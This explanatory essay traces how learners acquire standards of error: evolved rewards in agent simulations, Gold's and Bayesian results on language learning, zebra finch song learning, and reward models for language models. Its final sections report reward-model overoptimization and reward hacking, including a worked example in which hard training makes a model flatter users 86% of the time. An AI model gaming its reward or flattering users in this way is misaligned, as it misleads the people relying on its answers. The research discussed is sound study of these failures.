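Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) point out in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* that the original paper left out settings such as the learning rate and included no statistical tests. They rebuilt the world and ran each kind of agent 4,000 times, for up to 2,000 steps each time. They also tried agents that used a short list of if-then rules instead of neural networks. The table gives the average number of steps before the last agent in a population died, counting 2,000 for populations still alive at the end.

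| What the agents had | Neural networks | Lists of rules |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 | 1,277 |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 1,149 |
| Evolution only | 837 | 1,013 |
| Neither, with fixed weights | 905 | not run |

Agents that simply moved at random lasted 864 steps.

Learning combined with evolution came first in both columns, as Ackley and Littman had found. But evolution added only 61 steps to what the neural agents achieved by learning, and neural agents that evolved without learning died out sooner than those that moved at random. Selection may have had too little time to work. An agent with full energy could move for 333 steps without eating, and a typical population lasted only about three times as long.

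The learning-only agents inherited nothing, so selection had not shaped what they learned to seek, yet the neural ones still outlasted agents with fixed weights by 109 steps. So most of the benefit of learning in this version of the experiment did not depend on an evolved standard of error.

Replacing the networks with rules helped more than evolution did. Agents that both learned and evolved lasted 202 steps longer with rules than with networks. Rule-based agents that only learned lasted 74 steps longer than neural agents that both learned and evolved. The rules replaced both networks, so these figures don't show whether the agents gained a better evaluation or a better way of turning it into behaviour. The form in which an agent learns is also built in before learning starts.

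### Why some evaluation must come first

Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, argue that at least one evaluation has to be innate. When an animal changes its behaviour by learning, something must judge whether the change is an improvement. If the animal learned how to make that judgment, something else must have judged that learning, and so on without end unless some evaluation was not learned.

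This argument seems right, but it doesn't show that the unlearned evaluation must be good. The learning-only agents had unlearned evaluations that selection had not improved. The argument also allows an animal to learn nearly all its standards, provided it starts with one.

Batali and Grundy thought that Ackley and Littman had made the task too easy. The evaluation network received the agent's health and energy as inputs, the two quantities that determined which agents died and which reproduced. Selection only had to produce a network that rated more of each as better. Real animals have no such direct measure of their prospects of reproducing.

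In Batali and Grundy's simulations, nothing marked some inputs as more important than others. One of their worlds had sixteen situations, which the agent perceived as four binary digits, and each of its four actions flipped one digit. A situation with two 1s added a point to the agent's fitness, one with three or four 1s subtracted a point, and the rest made no difference. An agent could therefore gain a point by flipping a 1 at 0111 or a 0 at 0001. But agents could learn this only after they had evolved an evaluation that scored these situations correctly.

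Some populations evolved fairly accurate evaluations. The learners did better than agents whose behaviour was wholly innate in some simulations but not in others. The evolved evaluations tended to contain systematic distortions, many of which improved the agents' behaviour.

Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto showed in 2009 why a distorted evaluation might help. Their simulated agent lived on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another, and it could not eat while thirsty. Its fitness was the number of steps on which it was not hungry, so thirst did not directly lower its fitness. The researchers tried many rewards on learning agents and measured the resulting fitness. The successful rewards penalised thirst.

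An agent that gets a reward only for relieving hunger has to discover by chance that it must drink before it can eat. With a penalty for thirst as well, it gets a signal of progress as soon as it drinks. The critic in the corridor had to learn to supply this kind of signal, but here the agent has it from the start.

The penalty for thirst is an evaluation, but it also contains the expectation that drinking makes eating possible. In a world where the agent could eat while thirsty, the same penalty would cause it to make pointless trips to the water.

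### A learner who hears only correct sentences

A learner may need many built-in expectations even when its goal is undisputed, as in language learning. A child wants to speak as the people around her do, but she seems to get little correction of her grammar. In recordings that Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon studied in 1970, parents mostly approved or disapproved of their children's statements according to whether they were true. When a girl called Eve said of her mother "he a girl", her mother told her that was right.

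Later researchers found that parents rephrase ungrammatical sentences more often than grammatical ones, which could serve as a correction. But they also rephrase many grammatical sentences and leave many ungrammatical ones uncorrected. Gary Marcus calculated in 1993 that a child would have to repeat a sentence more than 85 times to be reasonably certain from such replies that it was ungrammatical, and no child does this for every sentence she might say.

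Suppose a child hears only correct sentences and is never told that a sentence is wrong. In E. Mark Gold's definition, a learner identifies a language in the limit if it eventually settles on the right rule and keeps it. Gold proved in 1967 that no learner can do this from correct sentences alone for every language in a class that contains all finite languages (those with a limited number of sentences) and at least one infinite language.

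The theorem allows the learner unlimited memory and computing power. The learner eventually sees every sentence of the language and never sees an incorrect one. But it must identify the language exactly, whatever order the sentences come in and however often they repeat.

The proof uses a teacher who exploits this freedom. Let the infinite language consist of "ha", "ha ha", "ha ha ha" and so on. Each finite language contains only the sentences up to some length. The teacher repeats "ha" until the learner guesses that this is the only sentence. A successful learner must eventually guess this, because "ha" may be the whole language. The teacher then adds "ha ha" and repeats the two sentences until the learner guesses the language with just those two, and continues in the same way with longer sentences. If the learner never makes one of these guesses, it fails to learn that finite language.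 If it makes them all, the teacher eventually presents every sentence of the infinite language, and the learner never stops changing its guess.

A learner that hears only sentences from the language it is learning, and guesses too large a language, may never hear anything that contradicts its guess, because every sentence it hears also belongs to the larger language. Gold showed that a learner can identify much larger classes of languages when each example is labelled as belonging to the language or not. The pupil who guessed addition until a sum was marked wrong could discover her mistake because her teacher marked every answer.

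The theorem shows that learning needs some restriction to succeed, but this could be a restriction on which languages the learner considers, the order of the sentences, or what counts as success. People have sometimes taken the theorem as proof that children are born with knowledge of grammar, but it does not show that the restriction has to be specific to language.

### Evidence from sentences nobody says

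Unlike Gold's teacher, parents don't choose their sentences to mislead, so it is informative when they never say a certain kind of sentence. English speakers say both "give a book to the library" and "give the library a book". They say "donate a book to the library", but most of them find "donate the library a book" odd. A child who hears "donate" hundreds of times, but never in the second pattern, has some reason to think the pattern is wrong with that verb.

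Bayes' rule measures how strong the reason is. Suppose the child is considering two grammars. The narrow one allows 10 types of sentence, and the broad one allows those 10 and 90 more. Suppose also that speakers pick at random from the types their grammar allows, each with the same probability. The child hears three sentences, and all three fit both grammars.

If the narrow grammar is correct, the probability of hearing those three types is (1/10)³, or one in a thousand. If the broad one is correct, it is (1/100)³, or one in a million. The three sentences therefore favour the narrow grammar by 1,000 to 1.

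If the child had started with a strong prior for the broad grammar, at 99 to 1, the odds after three sentences would be 1,000 to 99 in favour of the narrow one, so she should give it a probability of about 91%. The odds would have been almost even after two sentences, at 100 to 99, and would be about 100 to 1 after four.

No sentence in this example was wrong and nobody corrected the child, but she still acquired a standard by which 90 types of sentence count as errors. James Horning proved in 1969 that learners of this general kind can find the right grammar from correct sentences if those sentences come from a grammar with definite probabilities. His proof avoids Gold's result by dropping the assumption that a hostile teacher can present the sentences in any order.

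The whole gain depends on how the child's examples arise. Suppose a father reads aloud from one picture book, which contains only the 10 narrow types whichever grammar is correct. Both grammars then give the same probability to any three sentences from the book, so the odds should stay at 99 to 1 for the broad grammar.

If the child doesn't know this and still assumes that the sentences are a random sample, she will be 91% confident in the narrow grammar after three sentences, even if the broad one is true. Ten sentences from the book will multiply the odds in favour of the narrow grammar by ten billion, so more reading will only make her more certain of the mistake. Three sentences from a single conversation could have a similar effect, because people repeat themselves and each other.

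A learner can use missing examples as evidence only if it already expects its examples to be representative and considers the narrow grammar a possibility. Experience alone guarantees neither. An agent that learns from its own actions has a further problem, because a lack of successes with an action it never tries is no evidence against that action.

### "Goed" and the limits of child-sized data

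Children make mistakes they can't have copied. A child who has been saying "went" may begin to say "goed", which adults hardly ever say. She has extended the pattern of "walked" and "jumped" to a verb that doesn't follow it. In 1992, Marcus and colleagues examined 11,521 past tenses of irregular verbs in the recorded speech of 83 children and found a median rate of only 2.5% for such errors.

One proposal is that a child adds "-ed" to an irregular verb, as in "goed", when she fails to remember its past tense. As she hears "went" more often, she remembers it more reliably, and the memory blocks the rule. This explains how she could stop saying "goed" without correction, but only if she expects a verb to have one past tense. Otherwise she could take both "went" and "goed" to be correct, like "dreamed" and "dreamt".

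Ramscar, Dye and McCauley argued in 2013 that children can correct many of their speech errors through ordinary prediction. When a child expects to hear "mouses" and hears "mice", her prediction fails, and she can weaken that expectation without anyone commenting on her own speech. This would be an error signal of the kind Bickhard requires, because the child detects the failure herself. It does not determine whether she should apply the correction only to "mouse" or also to similar words such as "house".

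Experiments with language models can test what a learner with different expectations would learn from the same input. In 2023, Yedetore and colleagues trained neural networks on fewer than ten million words of transcribed speech to children, then tested how the networks formed questions. To turn "the boy who can swim is hungry" into a question, an English speaker moves "is" to the front. A learner might instead move the first auxiliary verb and produce "can the boy who swim is hungry". Most simple questions fit both rules. The networks favoured the rule based on word order, whereas children learn the one based on sentence structure.

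McCoy and Griffiths (2025) built a prior into a network's starting weights. They generated thousands of small artificial languages from a Bayesian model and adjusted the weights until the network could learn each language from a few examples. The network could then learn new patterns of this sort from far fewer examples than an ordinary network needed. The advantage was much smaller when they trained it on English speech to children. So a prior can replace a good deal of data when it closely matches the task.

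Very large language models form such questions correctly after training on vastly more text. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, warned that engineers can give a system as much skill as they like by adding either priors or data, so its skill doesn't show how well it generalises. Likewise, if an agent recognises a mistake in a situation it has never met, we need to know what it started with and how much experience it has had before we credit that experience. Chollet thought the two traditional views of the human mind, that it starts blank and that it is a collection of ready-made programs, are probably both wrong.

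### Evolution as the learner

One might reply that innate standards are learned too, but by the lineage. A rat's ancestors ate poisonous things for millions of years, and the rats alive today descend from those that learned to associate illness with taste. On this view, what a rat seems to know before it has any experience comes from the experience of its ancestors.

A calculation supports this reply. Suppose a new gene raises an animal's chance of surviving to breed by one percentage point. Estimating each survival rate to within half a point takes about 74,000 lives with the gene and as many without it, by the same formula that gave 738 mornings for Alice's bus stop. An individual has only one life, so it could not discover this difference, but a population of ten thousand would have supplied enough lives after about fifteen generations.

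Lineages can also benefit from what individuals learn, even though they don't pass it on in their genes. In *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, Hinton and Nowlan (1987) imagined an organism with twenty switches that help it only when all twenty are set correctly. If every switch were fixed at birth, one random organism in 1,048,576 would have the right combination, and the rest would be equally bad. Selection couldn't favour any organism over another until one with the right combination appeared.

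Hinton and Nowlan left some of the switches open so that the organism could try different settings during its life. An organism with ten correct switches and ten open ones has 1,024 combinations to try. With a thousand random tries, it has a 62% chance of finding the right one. Organisms that start with more correct switches tend to find it sooner and leave more offspring. The correct settings gradually spread through the genes, an example of the Baldwin effect. Hinton and Nowlan concluded that in hard searches like this, one learning trial can help evolution almost as much as producing and testing a new organism.

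Batali and Grundy object that the experimenter decided when an organism in the model had found the solution and should stop searching. The model explains how a lineage could acquire good settings more quickly if its members already had a standard for recognising them, but not how they got that standard.

*Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (Midler and Vazquez, 2026) describes evolution as selecting the state in which a network starts to learn. It contrasts this with genetic algorithms, which select networks for their performance at a task, and so for the finished skill. Unlike a finished skill, a good starting state may be useless until the learner has had some experience. For example, animals can inherit a readiness to learn which foods are poisonous without inheriting the knowledge of which ones are.

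It is less clear whether the lineage itself learns. It receives roughly one piece of feedback per life, the number of offspring, which depends heavily on luck. More importantly, nothing in the lineage compares this number with a target. Rats that died of poison left fewer descendants, so later rats were more like the survivors, but nothing in the lineage registered those deaths as errors. If learning from error requires the system to be able to detect the error, as Bickhard holds, evolution does not learn from error.

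This is also why evolution can end the regress of evaluations. An engineer selecting good thermostats would need a standard for choosing among them. Natural selection can produce creatures that have standards without using one itself, because animals that don't survive and breed disappear whether or not anything counts this as bad.

Evolution has biases, however. Mutations change some features of an animal more easily than others, and selection can act only on the variants that arise. The no-free-lunch theorem also applies to evolution as it does to individual learning, so neither can establish that the future will resemble the past. Evolution explains why an animal's expectations suit the places where its ancestors lived, but it gives no general reason to trust those expectations elsewhere.

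Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, accept that appealing to evolution might seem to "merely" move the problem from the individual to the species. In remarks they call speculative, they reply that early organisms probably had very simple links between sensing and moving, and lived in surroundings where a little flexibility was enough. More complicated animals came later, along with predators and competition. If so, no organism had to begin with a sophisticated standard of error, and each stage could build on the one before.

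### When the inherited standard is out of date

Animals respond to signs that went with reproductive success in the past, not to reproductive success itself. One such sign is a sweet taste, which usually meant energy. Rats will work for saccharin, which tastes sweet but provides no energy, so they treat it as a success even though their blood sugar doesn't rise. A rat that senses both taste and blood sugar could in principle learn that saccharin is useless, though it would have to give blood sugar more weight than taste, the earlier signal.

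Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008) ran into the same problem when they rewarded simulated agents for gaining energy, which the agents needed to stay alive. The agents came to neglect mating, which brought them no energy, and the experimenters had to add a separate reward for it. The energy reward had worked as intended for each agent, but a population that follows it alone will die out. No agent could have learned this from its own experience, because it had nothing to lose by leaving no offspring.

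An agent might do better if it could revise its own reward. *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (2024) reports a test of an algorithm that lets simulated creatures revise their rewards while they continue to learn. Without anyone changing the rewards for them, the population gave up a behaviour that the original reward had encouraged but that turned out to be harmful, and responded appropriately to new items the experimenter added to its world.

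Unlike the critic in the corridor, these creatures could change their built-in rewards. But the algorithm's designer had built in the procedure for changing them, and so had decided what would count as a reason to change a reward. If that procedure were unsuited to some new world, the creatures would revise their rewards badly, and they would need a further rule to notice the problem.

### A designed ancestry for machines

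Dupoux and colleagues propose to build AI systems along these lines. They object that engineers do most of the learning for current models. People choose the data, design the rewards, decide when to switch between kinds of training, and step in again when the model has to adapt to something new. They want the machine to do all this itself.

The design has three parts. System A learns by observation, for example by predicting what it will see next. System B learns by acting and receiving rewards. System M controls which of the two is learning or acting at any moment and where each gets its data. It uses a few simple signals to do this, such as how wrong the latest prediction was, how much energy the body has left, or whether a face is in view. A and B change throughout the agent's life, but M stays fixed.

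Many of the signals that M would use need very little machinery. Newborn babies attend to faces, and Dupoux and colleagues describe this as, in effect, a preference for a dark T-shape on a light background. Such a detector ensures that much of what a baby goes on to learn from will be faces, though it teaches her nothing about people. It selects the experience on which evaluations and expectations will operate, but isn't quite either one itself.

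Dupoux and colleagues argue that M could be fixed for life even though people learn how to learn, at school for instance. In their account, a fixed M could direct the agent's attention to a teacher and have A and B learn from what the teacher says. The agent could then pick up new methods of study while the rule that made it listen stayed the same.

A set of numbers, serving as a genome, would specify M and the starting states of A and B, so engineers would not write M by hand. A fitness function would score the agent at the end of its simulated life, and a second process would use the scores to adjust the genome for the next generation. This second process would get only one data point from each life, while the agent would learn from many events during that life.

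Dupoux and colleagues estimate that the method would therefore take millions of simulated lives, each with millions of data points, or at least a trillion data points in total. They suggest starting with simple, predictable worlds and gradually making them more varied, and they think fully autonomous learners of broad scope are probably decades away. They present a plan and report no experiment in which an agent of this kind learned anything.

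People would still have to write the fitness function and build the simulated worlds. In this respect the proposal is closer to animal breeding than to natural selection, because somebody decides in advance what counts as a successful life. An agent might never receive its fitness score during its life, and might learn from signals that no engineer chose, but its standards would still derive from the engineers' standard.

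The built-in signals could also reflect the fitness function imperfectly. Dupoux and colleagues point out that animals pursue stand-ins for fitness, such as play and exploration, and that these sometimes lead to addiction or self-harm when they no longer match the environment. They expect artificial agents with similar internal signals to have similar weaknesses. The fitness function can correct a bad signal only if the signal lowers an agent's score in some simulated world. If reaching the end of the level and reaching the coin earned the same score in every world, as in CoinRun, agents could inherit a preference for the ends of levels because nothing would select against it.

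## Standards copied from others and then used in solitary practice

A young male zebra finch copies his standard of error from another bird. In the sensory phase of song learning, he listens to an adult male, his tutor, and memorises the tutor's song, a short series of syllables in a fixed order. In the sensorimotor phase, he practises on his own for weeks, and his rough first sounds turn into a copy of the song. He gets no food or punishment for how well he sings. He uses the memorised song as a reference model and compares it with what he hears himself sing.

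### Hearing a wrong note

An A-sharp on the piano is a mistake only if the pianist meant to play a different note. Gadagkar, Puzerey and colleagues, in *Dopamine neurons encode performance error in singing birds* (2016), looked for a brain signal that marks mistakes of this kind. They recorded 125 neurons in 26 zebra finches, in a midbrain area that sends dopamine to Area X, which finches need for learning song. While a bird sang, a computer played a 50-millisecond burst of sound over one chosen syllable in a little under half of its renditions. The burst was either a piece of the bird's own song in the wrong place or a synthetic noise that resembled the song.

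Seventeen of the 125 neurons responded to the distortion. Their firing dropped by an average of 75% about 58 milliseconds after the distortion began, and it dropped on 94% of the distorted renditions. When the computer did not distort the syllable, the same neurons fired 77% more than usual at the time the distortion would have come. The researchers confirmed that 14 of the 125 neurons projected to Area X, and 13 of those 14 were among the seventeen that responded.

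The burst counted as an error only when it replaced something the bird was trying to sing. When the researchers played distorted and clean recordings to birds that weren't singing, the neurons responded to both in the same way, which suggests that the response during singing wasn't just a reaction to an unpleasant sound.

In ten birds, the computer distorted one syllable about half the time and another about a fifth of the time. Clean renditions of the first syllable raised firing by 67%, and those of the second by 22%. The birds had evidently come to expect distortion at the first syllable, so a clean rendition was a bigger surprise there, much as a good outcome produces a larger temporal-difference error when the prediction was low. According to the Simons Foundation's *How Practice Makes Perfect* (2017), birds compare their singing both with the memorised song and with a predicted quality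 that they update from recent practice.

These two comparisons can give different results. After days of hearing a syllable distorted every other time, the birds still registered the clean version as better than expected. If their target had drifted towards whatever they usually heard, the distorted version would gradually have become acceptable. Unlike Argyris's consultants, the birds lowered their expectations without lowering their standard.

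The signal also seems to change how birds sing. Birds raised the pitch of a syllable when Gadagkar and colleagues distorted only its low-pitched renditions, and lowered it when they distorted only the high-pitched ones. Kasdin, Duffy and Gadagkar (2025) describe later experiments in which researchers activated the dopamine fibres in Area X whenever a bird sang a syllable at a high pitch, and the bird then sang it higher. Disrupting the dopamine signal made birds worse at adjusting their pitch.

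However, the birds in the distortion experiments were adults with finished songs, so they may have been comparing each syllable with how they normally sang it and no longer with their memory of a tutor's song. The recordings show that a finch has an internal standard for each moment of his song, but not how he acquired it.

### Memorising a song by cancelling it

Gong, Duarte and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness is its own reward*, propose that the same circuit stores the tutor's song and compares the bird's own singing with it. The circuit memorises the song by learning to cancel it, and whatever it fails to cancel during practice is the error signal.

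The simulated circuit receives sound from the ears and input from HVC, a region that controls the timing of song. Each HVC neuron fires in a brief burst at its own moment in the song. In young birds, these neurons also respond to the tutor's song, so their bursts can mark time while the tutor sings. The circuit learns which sound usually arrives at each moment and suppresses its response to that sound.

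For example, suppose the tutor's song at one tick drives three groups of neurons with strengths of 5, 2 and 0. After enough listening, the circuit subtracts 5, 2 and 0 at that tick and stays almost silent. Later the young bird sings, and HVC runs through the same sequence. If his own sound also arrives as 5, 2 and 0, nothing is left over. If it arrives as 5, 2 and 3, the third group fires with a strength of 3. He has detected a mistake without having to recall the tutor's song and compare it with his own.

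Gong and colleagues built four variants of the circuit that differ in which connections learn. They trained all four on recordings of real zebra finch songs and compared them with recordings from the brains of adult finches. In eight birds, they had recorded 397 neurons while playing white noise over half the renditions of a syllable. In six birds, they had recorded 161 neurons before and after deafening, which removes the sound but presumably doesn't stop the subtraction. They also used each variant's error signal to train a simple artificial singer.

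| Connections that learn | Average activity when noise distorts the song | Match with the brain recordings | Syllables the artificial singer learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| From HVC to excitatory cells, in a circuit without inhibitory cells | Rises | Weaker | All |
| From HVC to excitatory cells, in a circuit with inhibitory cells | Rises | Weaker | All |
| Among excitatory cells | Does not rise | Better | Some |
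| Between excitatory and inhibitory cells, in both directions | Rises | Best | All |

The first two variants have to store the whole song in the connections from HVC, and real finches appear to have few of those. When Gong and colleagues made these connections sparse in the simulation, the error signals of both variants got worse. The variant that matched best stores the song in the local connections instead. It uses a Hebbian rule, which strengthens a connection when the cells at both ends are active together. Strengthening a connection from an inhibitory cell increases suppression, so the circuit learns to suppress the sounds that most often excite it.

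Training made this variant more sensitive to departures from the tutor's song and changed which sound left the circuit least active. Early in training, that sound was close to silence, and by the end it was the tutor's song. The bird is supposed to treat low activity in the circuit as success, so if he began to practise with an untrained circuit, he would do best to stop singing.

The artificial singer was an actor-critic system that built each syllable by mixing ready-made pieces of sound. Its reward was the negative of the excitatory cells' average activity. Within 2,500 trials it produced syllables that closely resembled the tutor's, and the experimenters never scored its singing.

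An agent can therefore acquire a detailed standard just by listening and then use it to generate its own rewards. But the minus sign in the reward was there from the start, and the singer could not have detected a wrong sign from experience, just as the critic in the corridor could not. If finches work this way, they inherit the disposition to aim at the standard they learn.

Gong and colleagues published the work with two reviews and had not yet revised it in response. The *eLife* assessment calls the study important and its approach solid, but says that Gong and colleagues do not always justify their learning rules and circuit design, and asks for more concrete predictions. One reviewer objected that a good match with the recordings doesn't explain why both directions of connection need to learn, and suggested training circuits in which only one does. The same reviewer asked why it matters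 that errors appear as a pattern across a few neurons if the artificial singer uses only the average, and recommended treating the singer as proof that the signal is sufficient for learning, not as a model of how birds learn. The other reviewer found the idea elegant but pointed out that self-guided reinforcement learning had been described before, and that the paper's emphasis on "anti-Hebbian" learning obscures the fact that its best variant includes a Hebbian rule.

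The theory is about how a young bird memorises a song, but the recordings come from adults, so they test only the finished circuit. Recordings from juveniles listening to a tutor would test the theory more directly, since the circuit's response to the tutor's song should fade as they learn it.

### The grandsons of birds that had no tutor

In *De novo establishment of wild-type song culture in the zebra finch* (2009), Fehér, Wang and colleagues tested whether finches simply copy whatever they hear. If they did, a tutor's bad song would be passed on to his pupils, and to their pupils, without improving. The researchers raised 17 males that never heard an adult male sing. These isolates developed noisy songs with an irregular rhythm, some overlong syllables and some stuttered ones. This was mainly because they had no tutor, as social isolation by itself had little effect.

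Fehér and colleagues then used some of the isolates as tutors, housing each with one young male in a soundproof box. The 13 pupils imitated nearly everything they heard and invented no syllables of their own. They reproduced syllables shorter than about 230 milliseconds at almost exactly the tutor's length, but shortened the longer ones, in one case from 367 milliseconds to 243. When a single syllable dominated the tutor's song, the pupil cut its share to between 20% and 30%, which is within the normal range.

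Some of these pupils later became tutors, and the changes accumulated. On a combined measure of the sound's fine structure, isolates averaged 1.3, the first pupils 0.3, later generations 0.03 and normal birds −0.4, so about three quarters of the gap between isolates and normal birds had closed. The gap closed by a similar amount for the length of time a bird holds one steady sound, and by a little under half for rhythm. The recovery took three or four generations and wasn't complete on every measure. In a small colony that Fehér and colleagues started with one isolate male and three females, the song also moved towards normal over the generations.

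They describe the process with a simple equation, in which a pupil's song is *c* times his tutor's plus contributions from his own genes and surroundings. If *c* is 1, copying errors accumulate and songs drift without limit. If *c* is below 1, the first tutor's influence fades and songs settle around a typical value. With a *c* of 0.5, an eighth of the first tutor's difference from that value would remain after three rounds of copying. Fehér and colleagues estimated *c* at 0.86 for fine structure, which would leave more than half of the difference after four rounds. The birds recovered faster than that, so the equation explains the speed of the recovery less well than it explains why songs don't drift.

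The colony's young birds had no normal song to learn from, because their only singing ancestor had never heard one. Yet their songs moved towards those of other zebra finches. Part of their standard for a good song therefore didn't come from any tutor, and probably came from their genes. The isolates had sung long syllables, so the young birds didn't shorten them simply because a finch's voice can't sustain them.

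In 2016, Makoto Araki and colleagues found a similar bias in zebra finches raised by Bengalese finches. The young birds learned their foster parents' syllables but separated them with the silent gaps of zebra finch song.

In a City College of New York press release, Ofer Tchernichovski, one of Fehér's co-authors, said that culture "appears to be encoded in the birds". That is a little too strong, because an isolate has the same genes and still sings badly. The bias seems to be a preference among sounds rather than a complete song that a bird could practise against, so it can improve a bad copy but can't replace the model. It may act when the young bird memorises the song or when he practises it. Either way, Gong and colleagues' circuit does not explain the bias, because in principle the circuit can learn to cancel any song that varies enough, including an isolate's.

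### Learning a standard from people's choices

Engineers have no formula for how helpful a language model's answer is, and people can read only a tiny share of the answers the model produces in training. So the engineers collect some human judgements, train a second model to predict them, and use this reward model to score answers that nobody has read. Like the finch's memory of his tutor, the reward model is a standard learned from others and then used without them.

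The judgements are usually comparisons. A person sees a question with two answers, A and B, and picks the better one. The reward model gives each answer a score *r*, and a formula published by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry in 1952 turns the two scores into a prediction of the choice:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))).

If answers A and B have equal scores, the probability that a person picks A is 50%. If A leads by 1 point, it is 73%, and if A leads by 3, it is 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made more probable. Suppose the model scores A at 0 and B at 1, and the person picks A. The model gave that choice a probability of only 27%, so training raises A's score and lowers B's. Because the formula gives the worse answer some chance of being picked, the model can learn from inconsistent judges if there are enough comparisons.

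The reward model predicts people's choices using only the difference between two answers' scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change its predictions. It can therefore learn from comparisons which of two answers is worse, but not whether either is good enough. If both answers are false, it still learns to give a higher score to the one people preferred.

### Higher scores, worse answers

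Once engineers have a reward model, they can train the language model by reinforcement learning to get high scores. A simpler method, best-of-*n*, generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when either method is taken too far. Having people judge enough answers would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. It judged 100,000 pairs of answers. Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of those judgements and used the smaller models' scores to optimise a language model's answers. They could then use the gold model to check whether the answers were actually getting better, which real training does not show.

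They measured how far the language model had moved from its starting point, the reference policy, by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is zero when two policies are identical and grows as the new one favours answers that the old one rarely gave. For best-of-*n* it is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which comes to 5.9 for a thousand answers and 10.0 for sixty thousand. If *d* is its square root, the gain in gold score from best-of-*n* follows

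*R* = *d*(α − β*d*),

where α and β depend on the reward model. At first the gain grows with *d*. It peaks at *d* = α/2β, and at twice that distance the answers are no better than they were at the start. Meanwhile the trained reward model's own score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after looking at values of *n* up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, ln *d* replaces *d* inside the bracket, so the gold score falls more slowly.

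Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher peaks. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. A common precaution is to penalise the language model for moving away from the reference policy. In these experiments the penalty worked like stopping early and did not produce better answers at a given distance from that policy, but Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

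The reason true quality falls isn't obvious. If the reward model's score were true quality plus random noise, and both followed bell curves with the same spread, true quality would keep rising, by half as much as the score. Gao and colleagues conclude that some other kind of error must be involved.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example of such an error. A language model gives one of three answers to a question. The first two come up 49% of the time each and have true qualities of 0.9 and 0.6. The third comes up 2% of the time and has a true quality of 0.4. The reward is 60% true quality and 40% some irrelevant feature. If that feature is flattery, and only the third answer flatters, the rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. The reward model gives the worst answer the highest reward, but it ranks the two common answers correctly, so it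 would look accurate in a test on typical answers.

Training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(*r*/λ), where a smaller λ means harder training, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Before training, the average true quality is 0.74. With λ at 0.1, the second answer becomes rare and the average rises to 0.82. With λ at 0.02, the model flatters 86% of the time and the average falls to 0.47, although the average reward keeps rising. Light training mostly moves probability between common answers that people have compared, while hard training moves it to the rare one they haven't. The critic in the corridor failed in a similar way when it gave its highest value to a dead end it had never visited.

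This also means that a flawed reward model doesn't always do harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model whose scores are all wrong by the same amount still ranks answers perfectly, so choosing the answer with the highest score can't lower quality. Harm depends on whether the reward model's errors favour something the language model can learn to do more often.

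### More comparisons and better judges

Some later methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on people's comparisons, but the problem remains. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also describes these methods, with GPT-4's judgements standing in for true quality.

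Another hope is that more human feedback would help. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, show how slowly it does. They prove, in a simplified setting, that the gain in true quality can be at most

σ√(2 min{*K*, ln(1 + 2*pM*)}).

Here σ is the spread of quality among possible answers, *K* is the KL divergence the engineers allow, and *M* is the number of comparisons. The fraction *p* is the share of possible answers relevant to a given question, so it reflects how much comparisons made for one question help with another. If *p* is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling set by the data by only 37%. The formula also suggests that each tenfold increase in comparisons justifies training about 2.3 units of divergence further, and that going beyond this risks over-optimisation.

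To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold standard and trained much smaller ones on its choices. They increased the number of comparisons by adding new questions, with 300 comparisons for each, and tested the results on 128 questions outside the training set. The best achievable quality rose roughly as the square root of ln *M*, as predicted, even when noise reversed a third of the choices. But ln *M* without the square root fitted almost as well in several cases, so the exact form is uncertain. They also only selected or reweighted answers from an unchanged language model, rather than training a new policy.

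Engineers can also collect new comparisons as the language model changes, so that people judge the odd answers it has begun to give. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that this slows over-optimisation, but that each round helps less than the last.

A judge that does better on tests isn't necessarily a better teacher. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compared reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict with reward models that give only the verdict. The reasoning models did better on fixed tests of judgement, but when both kinds were used to train language models, the verdict-only models produced better results in seven of eight matched comparisons. The two kinds had also been trained differently, so the reasoning itself may not be the cause, and another learned model again measured the quality of the results. Still,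 a fixed test contains only the errors that somebody thought to include, while a language model in training is in effect searching for errors that the test left out.

Reward models also have something like the finch's inborn bias. Engineers usually build them from language models already trained on large amounts of text. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traced differences in what reward models favour to the Llama or Gemma models they were built on. The differences persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models on different base models and controlled for the source and amount of preference data. The reward models' standards therefore did not come entirely from the people who made the comparisons.

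At OpenAI, a standard spread beyond the situations it was meant for. ChatGPT had an optional "Nerdy" personality, and a reward signal intended to pick out good answers in that style also favoured metaphors about goblins and other creatures. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, and a feedback loop in training carried the habit into other styles. OpenAI says in *Where the goblins came from* that it removed the signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. But it had begun training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, and employees testing that model noticed the goblins at once.

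### Where the finch is different

The finch hears its tutor sing, but the tutor never tells it which of two attempts was better. A reward model learns from such judgements, so the tutor's song is more like a set of answers written by people for a model to imitate. Gao and colleagues' language models had learned from answers of this kind before any reward model scored their output.

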